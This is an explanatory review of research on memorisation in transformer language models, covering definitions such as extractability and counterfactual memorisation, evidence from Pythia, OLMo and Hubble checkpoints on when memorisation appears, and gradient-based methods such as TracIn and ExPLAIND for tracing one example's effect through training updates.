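# Tracing the memorisation of training examples inside transformers, from checkpoints to single weights

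## What is a memorised example, and which parts of a transformer can be examined for it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a very large collection of text. Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, stock phrases and facts that many documents repeat. But a model will also continue certain training passages word for word when given their opening, which researchers call memorisation. This matters in practice because the passages may contain private details, copyrighted prose or the answers to a benchmark. It also raises the scientific question of where in the network such a passage is stored.

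A memorised example is a training example that the model reproduces or fits because it trained on that example, and not only because it learned general patterns. This cause is difficult to establish. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts definitions of memorisation into exact, approximate, prompt-based and influence-based ones, which can give different results for the same text. Studies that look for memorised examples inside networks mostly rely on extractability, a counterfactual comparison or wrong labels.

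### Three tests for memorisation

Extractability is the most common test because it needs only one model. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs it exactly when prompted with k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must decode greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable.

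Work on open models mostly tests for memorisation with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. A researcher takes 64 consecutive tokens from the training data, say from a software licence, and gives the model the first 32. The model adds the most probable next token to the text and repeats this until it has produced 32 tokens. If all 32 match the licence, the sequence is 32-extractable. A single mismatch means it is not, so small numerical differences between computers can change the result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, chose the two lengths "largely arbitrarily", because trying every reasonable pair would have taken about as much computation as retraining their models.

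Researchers can extract more sequences when they give the model a longer opening. On a test set weighted towards repeated text, Carlini's team extracted 33% of sequences from a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450. A sequence that fails the 32-token test may therefore still be in the model.

A sequence can also pass the test without being stored. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Good morning", which any model of English will complete. Estimates of how much extractable text is guesswork appear to depend on the method. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a model of similar size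 that had trained on the passages completed 40%. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compared the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. For the largest OPT and Llama models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorised were consistent with common text.

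The counterfactual definition deals with guessing directly. It compares models that trained with an example x against models that trained without it:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of some two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. A news text in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that were not. A stock-options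 notice that a website had filled in from a template scored 0.04, because models could learn nearly everything in it from the other notices.

This is the definition closest to the meaning of "because", and it is too expensive for large models. Even for a small GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain 50 models to score 50 passages. (Their cheaper ratio correlated with the counterfactual score at 0.71 on those passages, which is useful but no substitute.)

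Image classifiers allow a cleaner version of the test. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones. An Inception network, a standard image classifier of the time, still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but only 9.78% on new ones, which is about chance. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, the network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Nothing in a picture of a frog suggests the label "truck", so a network that answers "truck" must have stored that answer. Results about memorised labels may not apply to memorised text, however, because a wrong label conflicts with what the network has learned in general, while a memorised paragraph mostly follows the normal patterns of the language.

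### Recited, reconstructed and recollected sequences

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses simple rules to sort extractable sequences into three categories. Recited sequences occur more than five times in the training data; typical cases are software licences, liturgy and web page boilerplate. Reconstructed sequences follow a template, either a short repeating pattern or a series that counts upwards, like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", so a model could complete them without having been trained on them. The remaining sequences, which occur at most five times, are classed as recollected.

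The threshold has some support in data. Perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability, separates memorised from unmemorised sequences best at six duplicates and hardly at all for heavily duplicated text. Recited sequences made up most of the memorised text at every model size, but the recollected share grew from 4.49% in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in one with 12 billion.

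Reconstructed sequences can mislead a search for where a memory is stored, because the search may instead find the mechanism the model uses for counting. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, filtered out repeating sequences and code. They compared recited and recollected sequences with control sequences, which occur about as often but which the final model cannot complete. Each group has 32 sequences, so the averages rest on small samples.

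It is doubtful that the remaining split, between recited and recollected sequences, describes two mechanisms. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier trained small classifiers to sort sequences into categories using only the model's attention patterns. They scored each scheme on its worst category, using F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%. The scheme of Prashanth's team scored 64.7%, and a simpler one, with only unmemorised, guessed and recalled sequences, scored 89.0%. Fewer categories make the task easier, but their best three-way scheme still scored well above their best four-way scheme after they corrected for chance. One sequence that counts as recollected, with five duplicates, is a list of nearly identical file paths whose continuation largely repeats its opening. The classifiers did not use data from the MLPs, the other half of each layer, so a difference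 could still exist there. For now it seems safest to treat "recited" and "recollected" as facts about the training data.

Duplication affects memorisation under every definition, though not always in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of extraction rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to about 900. Prashanth and colleagues found that extra copies raise the odds of memorisation for rare sequences but make little difference above five copies. These results are hard to reconcile, and differences in models and prompt lengths may explain only part of the discrepancy. Both results are also observational, and text that people copy often may be easy to learn for other reasons.

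Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided that problem by randomly choosing how many copies of each text to include. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole collection, so a password that appears once in a small corpus is memorised better than the same password appearing once in a large one.

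Under the counterfactual definition, a document with more copies tends to score lower, because a model trained without one copy still learns from the others. Among about 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of copies and the counterfactual score. A much-copied licence is therefore clearly memorised under the extractability definition but hardly memorised under the counterfactual one.

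### From a layer down to a single weight

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and the model adds the outputs of both to the vectors.

The attention layer moves information between token positions using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much to draw from that position and from every earlier one, then mixes information in those proportions. These proportions are called attention weights, a confusing name because the model computes them afresh for every text rather than learning them in training.

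The MLP processes each position separately. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, write it in two steps. From the input vector x the MLP computes h = σ(Wx), and from h it computes the output o = Vh. Here W and V are matrices of trained weights and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The second step is the same as a sum:

o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

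Each hᵢ is a single number, the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is column i of V, the neuron's outgoing weight vector. Row i of W holds the neuron's incoming weights, which determine what inputs activate it. For example, three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 0.5 and outgoing vectors (1, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4) produce the output 2(1, 0) + 0(3, 3) + 0.5(0, 4) = (2, 2). The middle neuron has the largest outgoing vector but contributes nothing on this input because its activation is 0.

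The next level down from the neuron is the single weight, which is one cell of a matrix. Work at the "cell level" examines these weights individually. For instance, the cell in row 7 and column 3 of V sets how strongly neuron 3 affects the seventh number of the output.

| Unit | Number in Pythia-6.9B |
| --- | --- |
| Layer | 32 |
| Attention head | 1,024 |
| MLP neuron | 524,288 |
| Single weight, outside the token embeddings | about 6.4 billion |

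A weight direction is a pattern across many cells, so it does not fit into this series of smaller and smaller pieces. Any matrix V is a sum of simple patterns, V = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …, where each s is a strength and each a and b is a vector. Every cell of a pattern is one entry of a times one entry of b. Removing one pattern typically changes nearly every cell of V a little, while removing a neuron sets one whole column to zero. A neuron's outgoing vector is the special case in which b selects a single column.

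Researchers' findings depend partly on which parts of the transformer they examined. Chang and colleagues searched only the MLPs, because earlier work treats them as where the model stores knowledge, while Dentan and colleagues examined only attention.

### Gradients, checkpoints, probes and ablations

Training lowers a penalty called the loss, which for a language model is small when the correct next token gets high probability. The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all weights a little the other way:

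new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Optimisers used in practice, such as AdamW, rescale this step and add other terms. The Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps, each using a batch of about 2.1 million tokens, so a 64-token sequence makes up one part in 32,768 of its batch. Following a single example through training therefore takes special methods.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. If the model fails to complete a sequence at one checkpoint and succeeds at the next, the change happened between them. But if the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, comparing them doesn't show which step caused the change.

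Two tools, probes and ablations, can be applied to a model with fixed weights. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from the model's activations, for example whether the current passage is a memorised one. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it to produce the text. In an ablation, the researcher removes or overwrites a part of the model and observes what changes. In the small example above, setting the first neuron's activation to zero changes the output from (2, 2) to (0, 2). Other replacement values are possible, and the choice can affect the result. Ablation is the usual evidence for localisation, which means identifying the parts responsible for a behaviour.

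Ablating a component, which means removing it from a trained model, is a different experiment from training a model without it. In the random-label work, Zhang and colleagues also trained an Inception network without batch normalisation, a component that rescales activations, and it fitted the random labels perfectly. So a network can learn to memorise without batch normalisation, but we can't predict from this result what would happen if someone deleted it from a trained network whose other weights had adapted to it.

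*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used a training scheme that kept most neurons always active and switched on a few reserved ones only for particular examples. Turning off the reserved neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled handwritten digits from 100% to 0.1%. This shows that training can confine memorised examples to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training stores them in any one place.

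### Why the evidence comes from Pythia and OLMo

All of these tests require the training data, because researchers must search it to confirm that it contained a passage and to count the copies. Studying when the model learned the passage also requires checkpoints saved during training. Most models with public weights are released without searchable training data or these checkpoints.

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for such studies. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, all models saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

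The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are newer and larger. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their full training data and thousands of checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data and checkpoints from every stage of development. Pretraining alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times Pythia's 300 billion. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which abilities emerge in the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360 models, with about 20 checkpoints for each.

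Memorisation research still relies on Pythia, largely because other researchers have already done the compute-heavy search for its memorised and duplicated sequences. Eichin and colleagues chose it partly because exhaustive lists of these sequences exist. However, they found no saved optimiser states to go with the checkpoints, so they had to estimate part of what the optimiser did.

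## When during training does memorisation appear?

The simplest way to find when memorisation happened is to take sequences that the finished model can complete and run them through its earlier checkpoints. Researchers also run control sequences, which the finished model cannot complete, so that general improvement shows up in both groups. They track the loss, 32-extractability and token accuracy, which is the share of continuation tokens that the model ranks first given the true text up to that point.

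### Loss, token accuracy and extractability in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues computed these curves for six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 33 checkpoints between step 0 and step 130,000. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average loss on recited sequences separated from that of the controls by step 256, and the average loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the rate for controls. Extractability came much later. The gap in average loss was widest about halfway through training, and even then just under half of the memorised sequences were 32-extractable.

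This lag arises largely because extraction requires many correct tokens in a row. If a model got each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would get 32 in a row right less than once in 1,000 tries. It would need about 98% accuracy per token to succeed half the time. Real errors cluster, so models reproduce whole sequences more often than this calculation predicts, but a steady rise in token accuracy still produces a late jump in extractability.

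An error also lowers the score more when the model generates freely, because the model then continues from its own mistake. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which the true continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud". A model that writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" scores only 3 out of 10, although it has most of the sentence, because every later word is in the wrong place. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found that in the finished models of six families, most sequences score low, but there is a sharp spike at a perfect match. The effect of early errors on later words probably contributes to this pattern.

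The early gap in loss may not reflect memorisation. Eichin's team used the models trained on the Pile without near-duplicates, which *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) puts at 207 billion tokens. The first 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion of these, or 1%. If copies are spread evenly through the data, a sequence with five copies has only about a 5% chance of appearing in those steps. So most recollected sequences probably had lower loss than the controls before the model had trained on them. They may be easier to predict, or the data may contain variants of them that a count of exact copies misses.

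The early date is more plausible for recited sequences, at least those with many copies. A passage with 1,000 copies would have come up two or three times by step 256. But the 80% figure at step 10,000 must also include text that the model can predict without having stored it, since it has seen only about a tenth of the data by then. The controls don't remove this problem, because they are matched on the number of copies and not on how predictable the text is.

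Eichin and colleagues also tracked the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. Scores levelled off between steps 5,000 and 10,000, by which time much of the gain in token accuracy had already happened. They conclude that memorisation develops while models are acquiring basic linguistic competence, or even before. That may be right for much-repeated text, but for rare text it depends on how much of the early gain in token accuracy is memorisation.

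The sample also has a selection effect. It includes a memorised sequence only if the final model can complete it, so the curves leave out anything a model memorised at step 20,000 but lost by step 100,000.

### Inserting texts at chosen times

Researchers who insert the texts themselves avoid most of these difficulties, because they know when the model saw each text and can compare it with texts they held back. For their Hubble models, Wei and colleagues placed each new text between two documents in a 2,048-token training sequence, so that it looked like any other document. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions, to keep the copy counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller of their two training sets, which has 100 billion tokens.

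To study timing, Wei's team trained six 1-billion-parameter models on this smaller set. Two received all the insertions in either the first or second half of training, and the other four each received them in a different quarter. The team tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps through step 48,000. For texts with 256 copies, they measured the probability that the model gave to inserted Wikipedia passages and how often it preferred a sentence it had seen to an unseen paraphrase. In all four quarter-length runs, both measures rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked once the last one had gone in, and then decayed.

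The model given the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. The model given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model given the same number of copies throughout training.

This is the clearest evidence that memorised text fades when a model stops seeing it, because the researchers controlled both the number of copies and their timing. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. But they did not run the timing experiments on their larger models, and recency may not be the only cause. The learning rate fell tenfold over each run, so the updates after a late insertion were not only fewer but also smaller, on average, than those after an insertion in the first quarter.

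The result also helps explain the Pythia curves. Copies of a licence or a prayer recur throughout ordinary training, and later copies can restore the model's memory of the text, making it look as if the model learned it once, early on.

### Uneven absorption over a training run

Hubble's insertions are artificial, and researchers have disagreed about whether order matters for ordinary training data. In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found that it did not. Memorised sequences followed a Poisson process along the training order, so they appeared at a constant average rate and independently of one another.

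Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that the Pythia team had expected later data to be easier to extract, and that after the first null result, studies with better methods confirmed this. One of those studies, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, treats all the text between two checkpoints, or 1,000 batches, as a group that the model saw at the same moment. It uses only the first pass through the data, up to about step 95,000, so that each group has a single date of exposure.

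Recency is only part of the explanation. Reviewing work by several groups, Biderman and colleagues report that models absorb new sequences most readily when they are 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. They also report that memorisation scores spike at the end of training, that earlier data fade unless the model sees them again, and that later checkpoints memorise text more readily, even text unlike the training data. Biderman and colleagues do not try to reconcile this last finding with the early peak at 10–20%, and it is hard to see how both fit together.

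A theory of when memorisation appears would probably have to combine spare capacity, linguistic competence and competition from other data. At the very start of training, a model has plenty of spare capacity but may lack the representations of words and phrases needed to encode a paragraph. Later it has those representations but less spare capacity. This is a reasonable guess, but no existing theory uses these factors to predict the rate of memorisation.

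### Do larger models memorise faster?

In an early study, *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured how memorisation proceeds in models of different sizes. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first given the preceding text, and asked how many times a model had to see its training data to memorise a given share of the tokens. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorise 90% of the tokens.

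Larger models memorised more of the data before their performance on held-out text began to worsen, so overfitting did not explain the difference between larger and smaller models. Larger models also memorised faster at the same learning rate. The one exception was among masked language models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Smaller masked models reached low levels of memorisation faster than larger ones, but reached high levels more slowly. A model with 355 million parameters memorised nouns and numbers before verbs and adjectives, which is a privacy concern because names and phone numbers consist of nouns and numbers.

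The same team measured forgetting by training a model partway, training it once on a batch of held-out text, and then resuming normal training. Token accuracy on the batch dropped quickly at first and then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Repeating the batch several times raised the baseline by a few hundredths at most, and spacing out the repeats made almost no difference.

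The baseline is difficult to interpret as memory. A model that never saw the batch would also predict many of its tokens, and a larger model would predict more of them, so at least part of the rise with size could be general ability. In these experiments, perplexity on the batch also kept rising after token accuracy had settled, which means the model assigned the text lower probability but still ranked about as many of its tokens first.

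Tirumala's team also found that the baseline, the level that accuracy reached after long further training, was nearly the same whether they introduced the batch in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data. This does not contradict Hubble, because memorisation of Hubble's last-quarter texts had little time to fade before the final test.

Eichin and colleagues (2026) also find that larger models forget less, as other training data and weight decay do less damage to memorised sequences in the larger Pythia models. But they report that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster.

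The two studies may not be measuring the same thing. Tirumala's team counted every token in a small corpus over many passes. Eichin's team drew a separate sample for each Pythia model from the sequences that model had memorised after about one and a half passes. The largest model's sample can therefore include difficult sequences that the smallest model never memorised, which would make the larger model look slower. Tracking the same sequences in models of every size would make the comparison fairer.

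Hubble inserted the same texts into the training data of its 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. The larger model memorised more at the same number of copies, and its memorisation was detectable with fewer copies. This is evidence that a larger model needs fewer exposures, which is closer to what Tirumala and colleagues claimed, but it does not show how early in a run the memories form.

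When memorisation appears may depend heavily on the training data. Chen and colleagues compared 20 models from six families and found that, within a family, the share of memorised sequences rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Between families, the share differed by up to a factor of 100. It was close to 10% for StarCoder, which was trained only on code, and lowest for the first OLMo models. Curves measured on Pythia may therefore not apply to StarCoder or OLMo.

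### Can an early checkpoint predict the final model?

If memories form early, a developer could test a partly trained model and stop the run when it has begun to memorise something sensitive. In their 2023 prediction study, Biderman and colleagues tried this with the 32-token test. They used the sequences that a model could complete at a checkpoint to predict which ones it would complete at the end of training. They considered only the first 23 million training sequences, which every checkpoint they tested had already seen.

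In the table, precision is the share of listed sequences that the final model can also complete. Recall is the share of the final model's memorised sequences that were already on the list. The figures are for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Sequences seen so far | Share of training | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
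| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The model can still recite at the end of training most of the sequences it could recite early on. But a list of those early sequences misses half of what the final model will have memorised, and someone who wants to keep private data out of a model cares mainly about the missed half. An earlier draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code. Smaller, fully trained models also missed many of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. One with 70 million parameters had memorised only 20% of them, and one with 1.4 billion had memorised 55%. The remaining practical advice was to put sensitive text at the start of training, where a test has the best chance of detecting its memorisation in time.

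The model had seen all of these sequences by the first checkpoint, yet half of those it eventually memorised became extractable only later. It may have seen more copies of them in the meantime, or it may have improved enough to fill in the last few tokens of sequences it had already mostly stored. The list of extractable sequences at each checkpoint is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

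Eichin and colleagues got a more encouraging result by using loss instead of strict extractability. At step 10,000, a simple linear classifier given only a sequence's loss could tell memorised from control sequences with 84.4% accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter model and 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was lower in the larger model because larger models predict the control sequences well too. Adding information from gradients improved both figures, as the next section explains.

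But accuracy on this sample does not carry over to a whole training set. Half of the sample's 128 sequences were memorised, whereas models memorise at most about 1% of their training data, according to an estimate that Dentan and colleagues cite. If 1% of a corpus were memorised and the classifier were right 84% of the time about both memorised and non-memorised sequences, only about 5% of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. Eichin's team present their classifier as a proof of concept, not a rival to the earlier method, and the 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues still lists predicting specific memorised sequences as an open problem.

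### How far to trust an output test

Most of the Pythia results start from a published list of 32-extractable sequences. When Eichin and colleagues re-ran the test on sequences from this list, 10–20% failed, across model sizes. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, so the likely cause is small numerical differences between computers, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. This matters more for dating memorisation than for counting memorised sequences, because a sequence that fails at one checkpoint may pass at the next due to a tiny change in the scores of nearly tied tokens rather than new memorisation. Token accuracy and loss are much less sensitive to such small changes.

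Other sequences are extractable because the model can guess them. Dentan and colleagues separate these from recalled sequences by comparing the prompt with its continuation. A sequence counts as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its overlap score reaches 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. ROUGE-3 is based on shared runs of three tokens. Every other extractable sequence counts as recalled. Tuning the threshold improved their classifiers by only 0.2 percentage points.

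They argue from this that memorisation after a handful of exposures may be an illusion. In the older scheme, the classifiers were least accurate on recollected sequences, which have few copies, and often confused them with templates or heavily repeated text. This fits the arithmetic above, in which rare sequences had low loss before the model was likely to have encountered them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the classifiers used only attention patterns and the Hubble experiments do find effects at low copy counts. In Hubble, inserting test questions just once each in 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

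The overlap rule also misses text that a model can predict from general knowledge of the language, because it only catches text that the model can predict from the prompt. If the rest of a stock legal phrase shares no words with its opening, it would count as recalled, even if a model that had never seen the document would complete it.

Tests can also miss memorisation, and these errors are harder to count because a model can store text that it does not produce. In Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss revealed memorisation of inserted Wikipedia passages at four copies, while exact generation showed none until 16. Loss also has a detection limit. Wei's team measured how well loss separates inserted passages from held-out ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For passages from little-read books, in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500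 billion tokens, loss scored 0.539 at one copy, 0.732 at 16 and 0.996 at 64.

The amount of memorisation detected also depends on how the model is sampled and prompted. Chen and colleagues cite work in which other sampling methods suggest that models have memorised more than greedy decoding reveals. The prompt can make a larger difference. The Hubble models' training data included invented biographies, each ending in a long random identifier. When a biography had many copies in the data, the models could generate its identifier from the rest of the text, but given only the person's name, they continued with a generic sentence.

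The weights were the same in both cases, so the second prompt would have given a false negative. Every forgetting curve has the same uncertainty, because when a checkpoint stops producing a text, its outputs alone do not show whether training erased the text or only made it harder to elicit.

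## How can one example's effect be followed through the training updates?

Roughly one million training sequences separate two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, so comparing the checkpoints does not show which sequences caused a change in the model. Researchers can narrow down the cause by splitting the change in loss at a single update into parts and attributing each part to a training example, a weight or both.

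### The gradient times the weight change

When an update is small, the change in an example's loss is roughly its gradient times the weight change:

change in loss ≈ g₁ × (change in weight 1) + g₂ × (change in weight 2) + …

Here g₁ is the gradient for weight 1. If g₁ is 2 and an update raises weight 1 by 0.01, that change raises the loss by about 0.02.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this to estimate how much training on one example, z, helps a model predict another, x. Their method, TracIn, assumes plain SGD, in which training on z changes the weights by minus the learning rate times z's gradient. It follows that

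reduction in the loss on x ≈ learning rate × (gradient of x · gradient of z)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. TracIn sums this over the steps that used z, and if z shared a batch with others it gets only its share of the credit. Retracing every step of a long run is impractical, so the usual version evaluates the formula only at saved checkpoints. On a small network for handwritten digits, where Pruthi's team could follow every step, the predicted changes in loss correlated with the real ones at 0.978.

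If x and z are the same example, the result is that example's self-influence, which Pruthi and colleagues treat as a likely sign of memorisation. They replaced 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels with wrong ones and ranked all the pictures by self-influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels.

The counterfactual test gives a single copy of a much-repeated licence almost no credit. TracIn instead credits each copy with the reduction in loss at the step that used it, but its score does not predict what would have happened without that copy.

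Loss change allocation uses the same products but keeps them separate for each weight. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the loss on the whole training set of small image classifiers. A weight helps at a given step if its movement lowers the loss. On average, only 50% to 58% of the weights with any effect helped at a given step, and a typical weight helped about half the time. Most of what a single weight does at a single step is therefore noise, so a claim about where a network learned something has to be based on a sum over many weights or many steps. Summed over the whole of training, the first and last layers of one network surprisingly raised the loss, perhaps because their updates lagged behind those of the other layers.

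The basic formula also becomes inaccurate if the gradient changes during the step. Lan's team reduced this error by measuring the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step and giving the middle value four times the weight of each of the others.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) later extended this method to split the change in loss along chosen directions in weight space instead of individual weights. It found groups of examples whose total loss fell smoothly while their loss along one direction changed suddenly. In one case, the loss on two similar kinds of noun phrase changed in opposite ways along the same direction. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide several changes that partly cancel out.

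### An exact account of one AdamW update

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which makes one example's effect harder to follow. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum or the first moment, and another of their squares, called the second moment. It changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so weights whose gradients are usually small still change by sizeable amounts. An example's gradient therefore affects the weights for many steps after it is computed, and AdamW rescales it separately for each weight. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

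Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, derived an exact decomposition for this optimiser that covers training examples and weights together. In their later study of Pythia, Eichin and colleagues apply it to the loss on a sequence x at one update:

change in loss on x = contributions of the training sequences in the batch + contribution of momentum + contribution of weight decay

Every contribution has the form −Φ · u. The vector u is one part of what the optimiser subtracts from the weights:

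| Source | Part of the update, u |
| --- | --- |
| Training sequence z | α(1 − β) × gradient of z ÷ √v |
| Momentum | αβ × m ÷ √v |
| Weight decay | αλ × current weights |

Here α is the learning rate, β is the fraction of the old momentum that AdamW keeps at each step, m is the momentum before the update, v is the second moment and λ sets the strength of weight decay. (The full formulas also include gradient clipping, a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

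The other vector, Φ, is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This averaging makes the result exact, just as average speed multiplied by time gives the exact distance even if the speed varies. A computer can only average over a finite number of points, so accuracy depends on how many it uses. For a small transformer trained on modular addition, 10 points reproduced 74.8% of the model's decisions and 100 points reproduced all of them.

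Each contribution is also a product of three factors:

contribution = −(sensitivity) × (update size) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of Φ, so it measures how strongly the loss on x reacts to changes in the weights. Update size is the length of u. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between Φ and u. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

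Suppose a model has two weights and Φ is (3, 4), which has length 5. The example's own update is (0.03, 0.04), and the batch contains two other examples.

| Source | Subtracted from the weights | Effect through weight 1 | Effect through weight 2 | Change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example itself | (0.03, 0.04) | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Second example | (−0.02, −0.01) | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
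| Third example | (−0.04, 0.03) | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Whole update | (−0.03, 0.06) | +0.09 | −0.24 | −0.15 |

The example's own update has length 0.05 and points the same way as Φ, so its alignment is 1 and it lowers the loss by 5 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.25. The second example's update has an alignment of about −0.89 and undoes part of this reduction. The third example's update moves the weights as far as the first but at right angles to Φ, so it leaves the loss unchanged. Although the example's own update lowers its loss through both weights, the whole update raises it through weight 1.

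This decomposition is exact, but it doesn't show how training would have gone without z. Removing z from the batch would have changed the second moment, the clipping and every later gradient, all of which the decomposition holds fixed. In the ExPLAIND paper, Eichin and colleagues say that they did not design the method to give causal explanations. When they used its scores to predict the effect of removing training data from small image tasks, it did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than another method, TRAK, but none of the methods did well.

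The scores were more useful for ranking weights. ExPLAIND kept the highest-scoring weights in a small image network and set the other 70–99% to zero. The resulting network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains the network during pruning.

### Self-alignment in Pythia

To apply this to memorised text, Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 33 Pythia checkpoints. They added the memorised and control sequences to a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data. They could then measure a sequence's self-alignment, which is the cosine between its Φ and the part of the update that it causes.

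In the 1-billion-parameter model, self-alignment for most of training was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for controls. Eichin's team conclude that self-alignment enables memorisation, since an update in the right direction lowers the loss more than an equally large update in another direction.

The reason the groups differ is less clear. With plain SGD and a very small step, every sequence would have a self-alignment of 1, because its update would be its own gradient. Under AdamW, most of the shortfall must come from dividing by √v. For the earlier gradient (3, 4), if both weights usually have gradients of similar size, the update points the same way and the alignment is 1. If the first weight's gradients are usually ten times smaller than the second's, the update is proportional to (30, 4) and the alignment falls to 0.70. A high self-alignment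 therefore means that AdamW's rescaling changes the direction of a sequence's gradient relatively little, and nobody has explained why memorised text should have this property.

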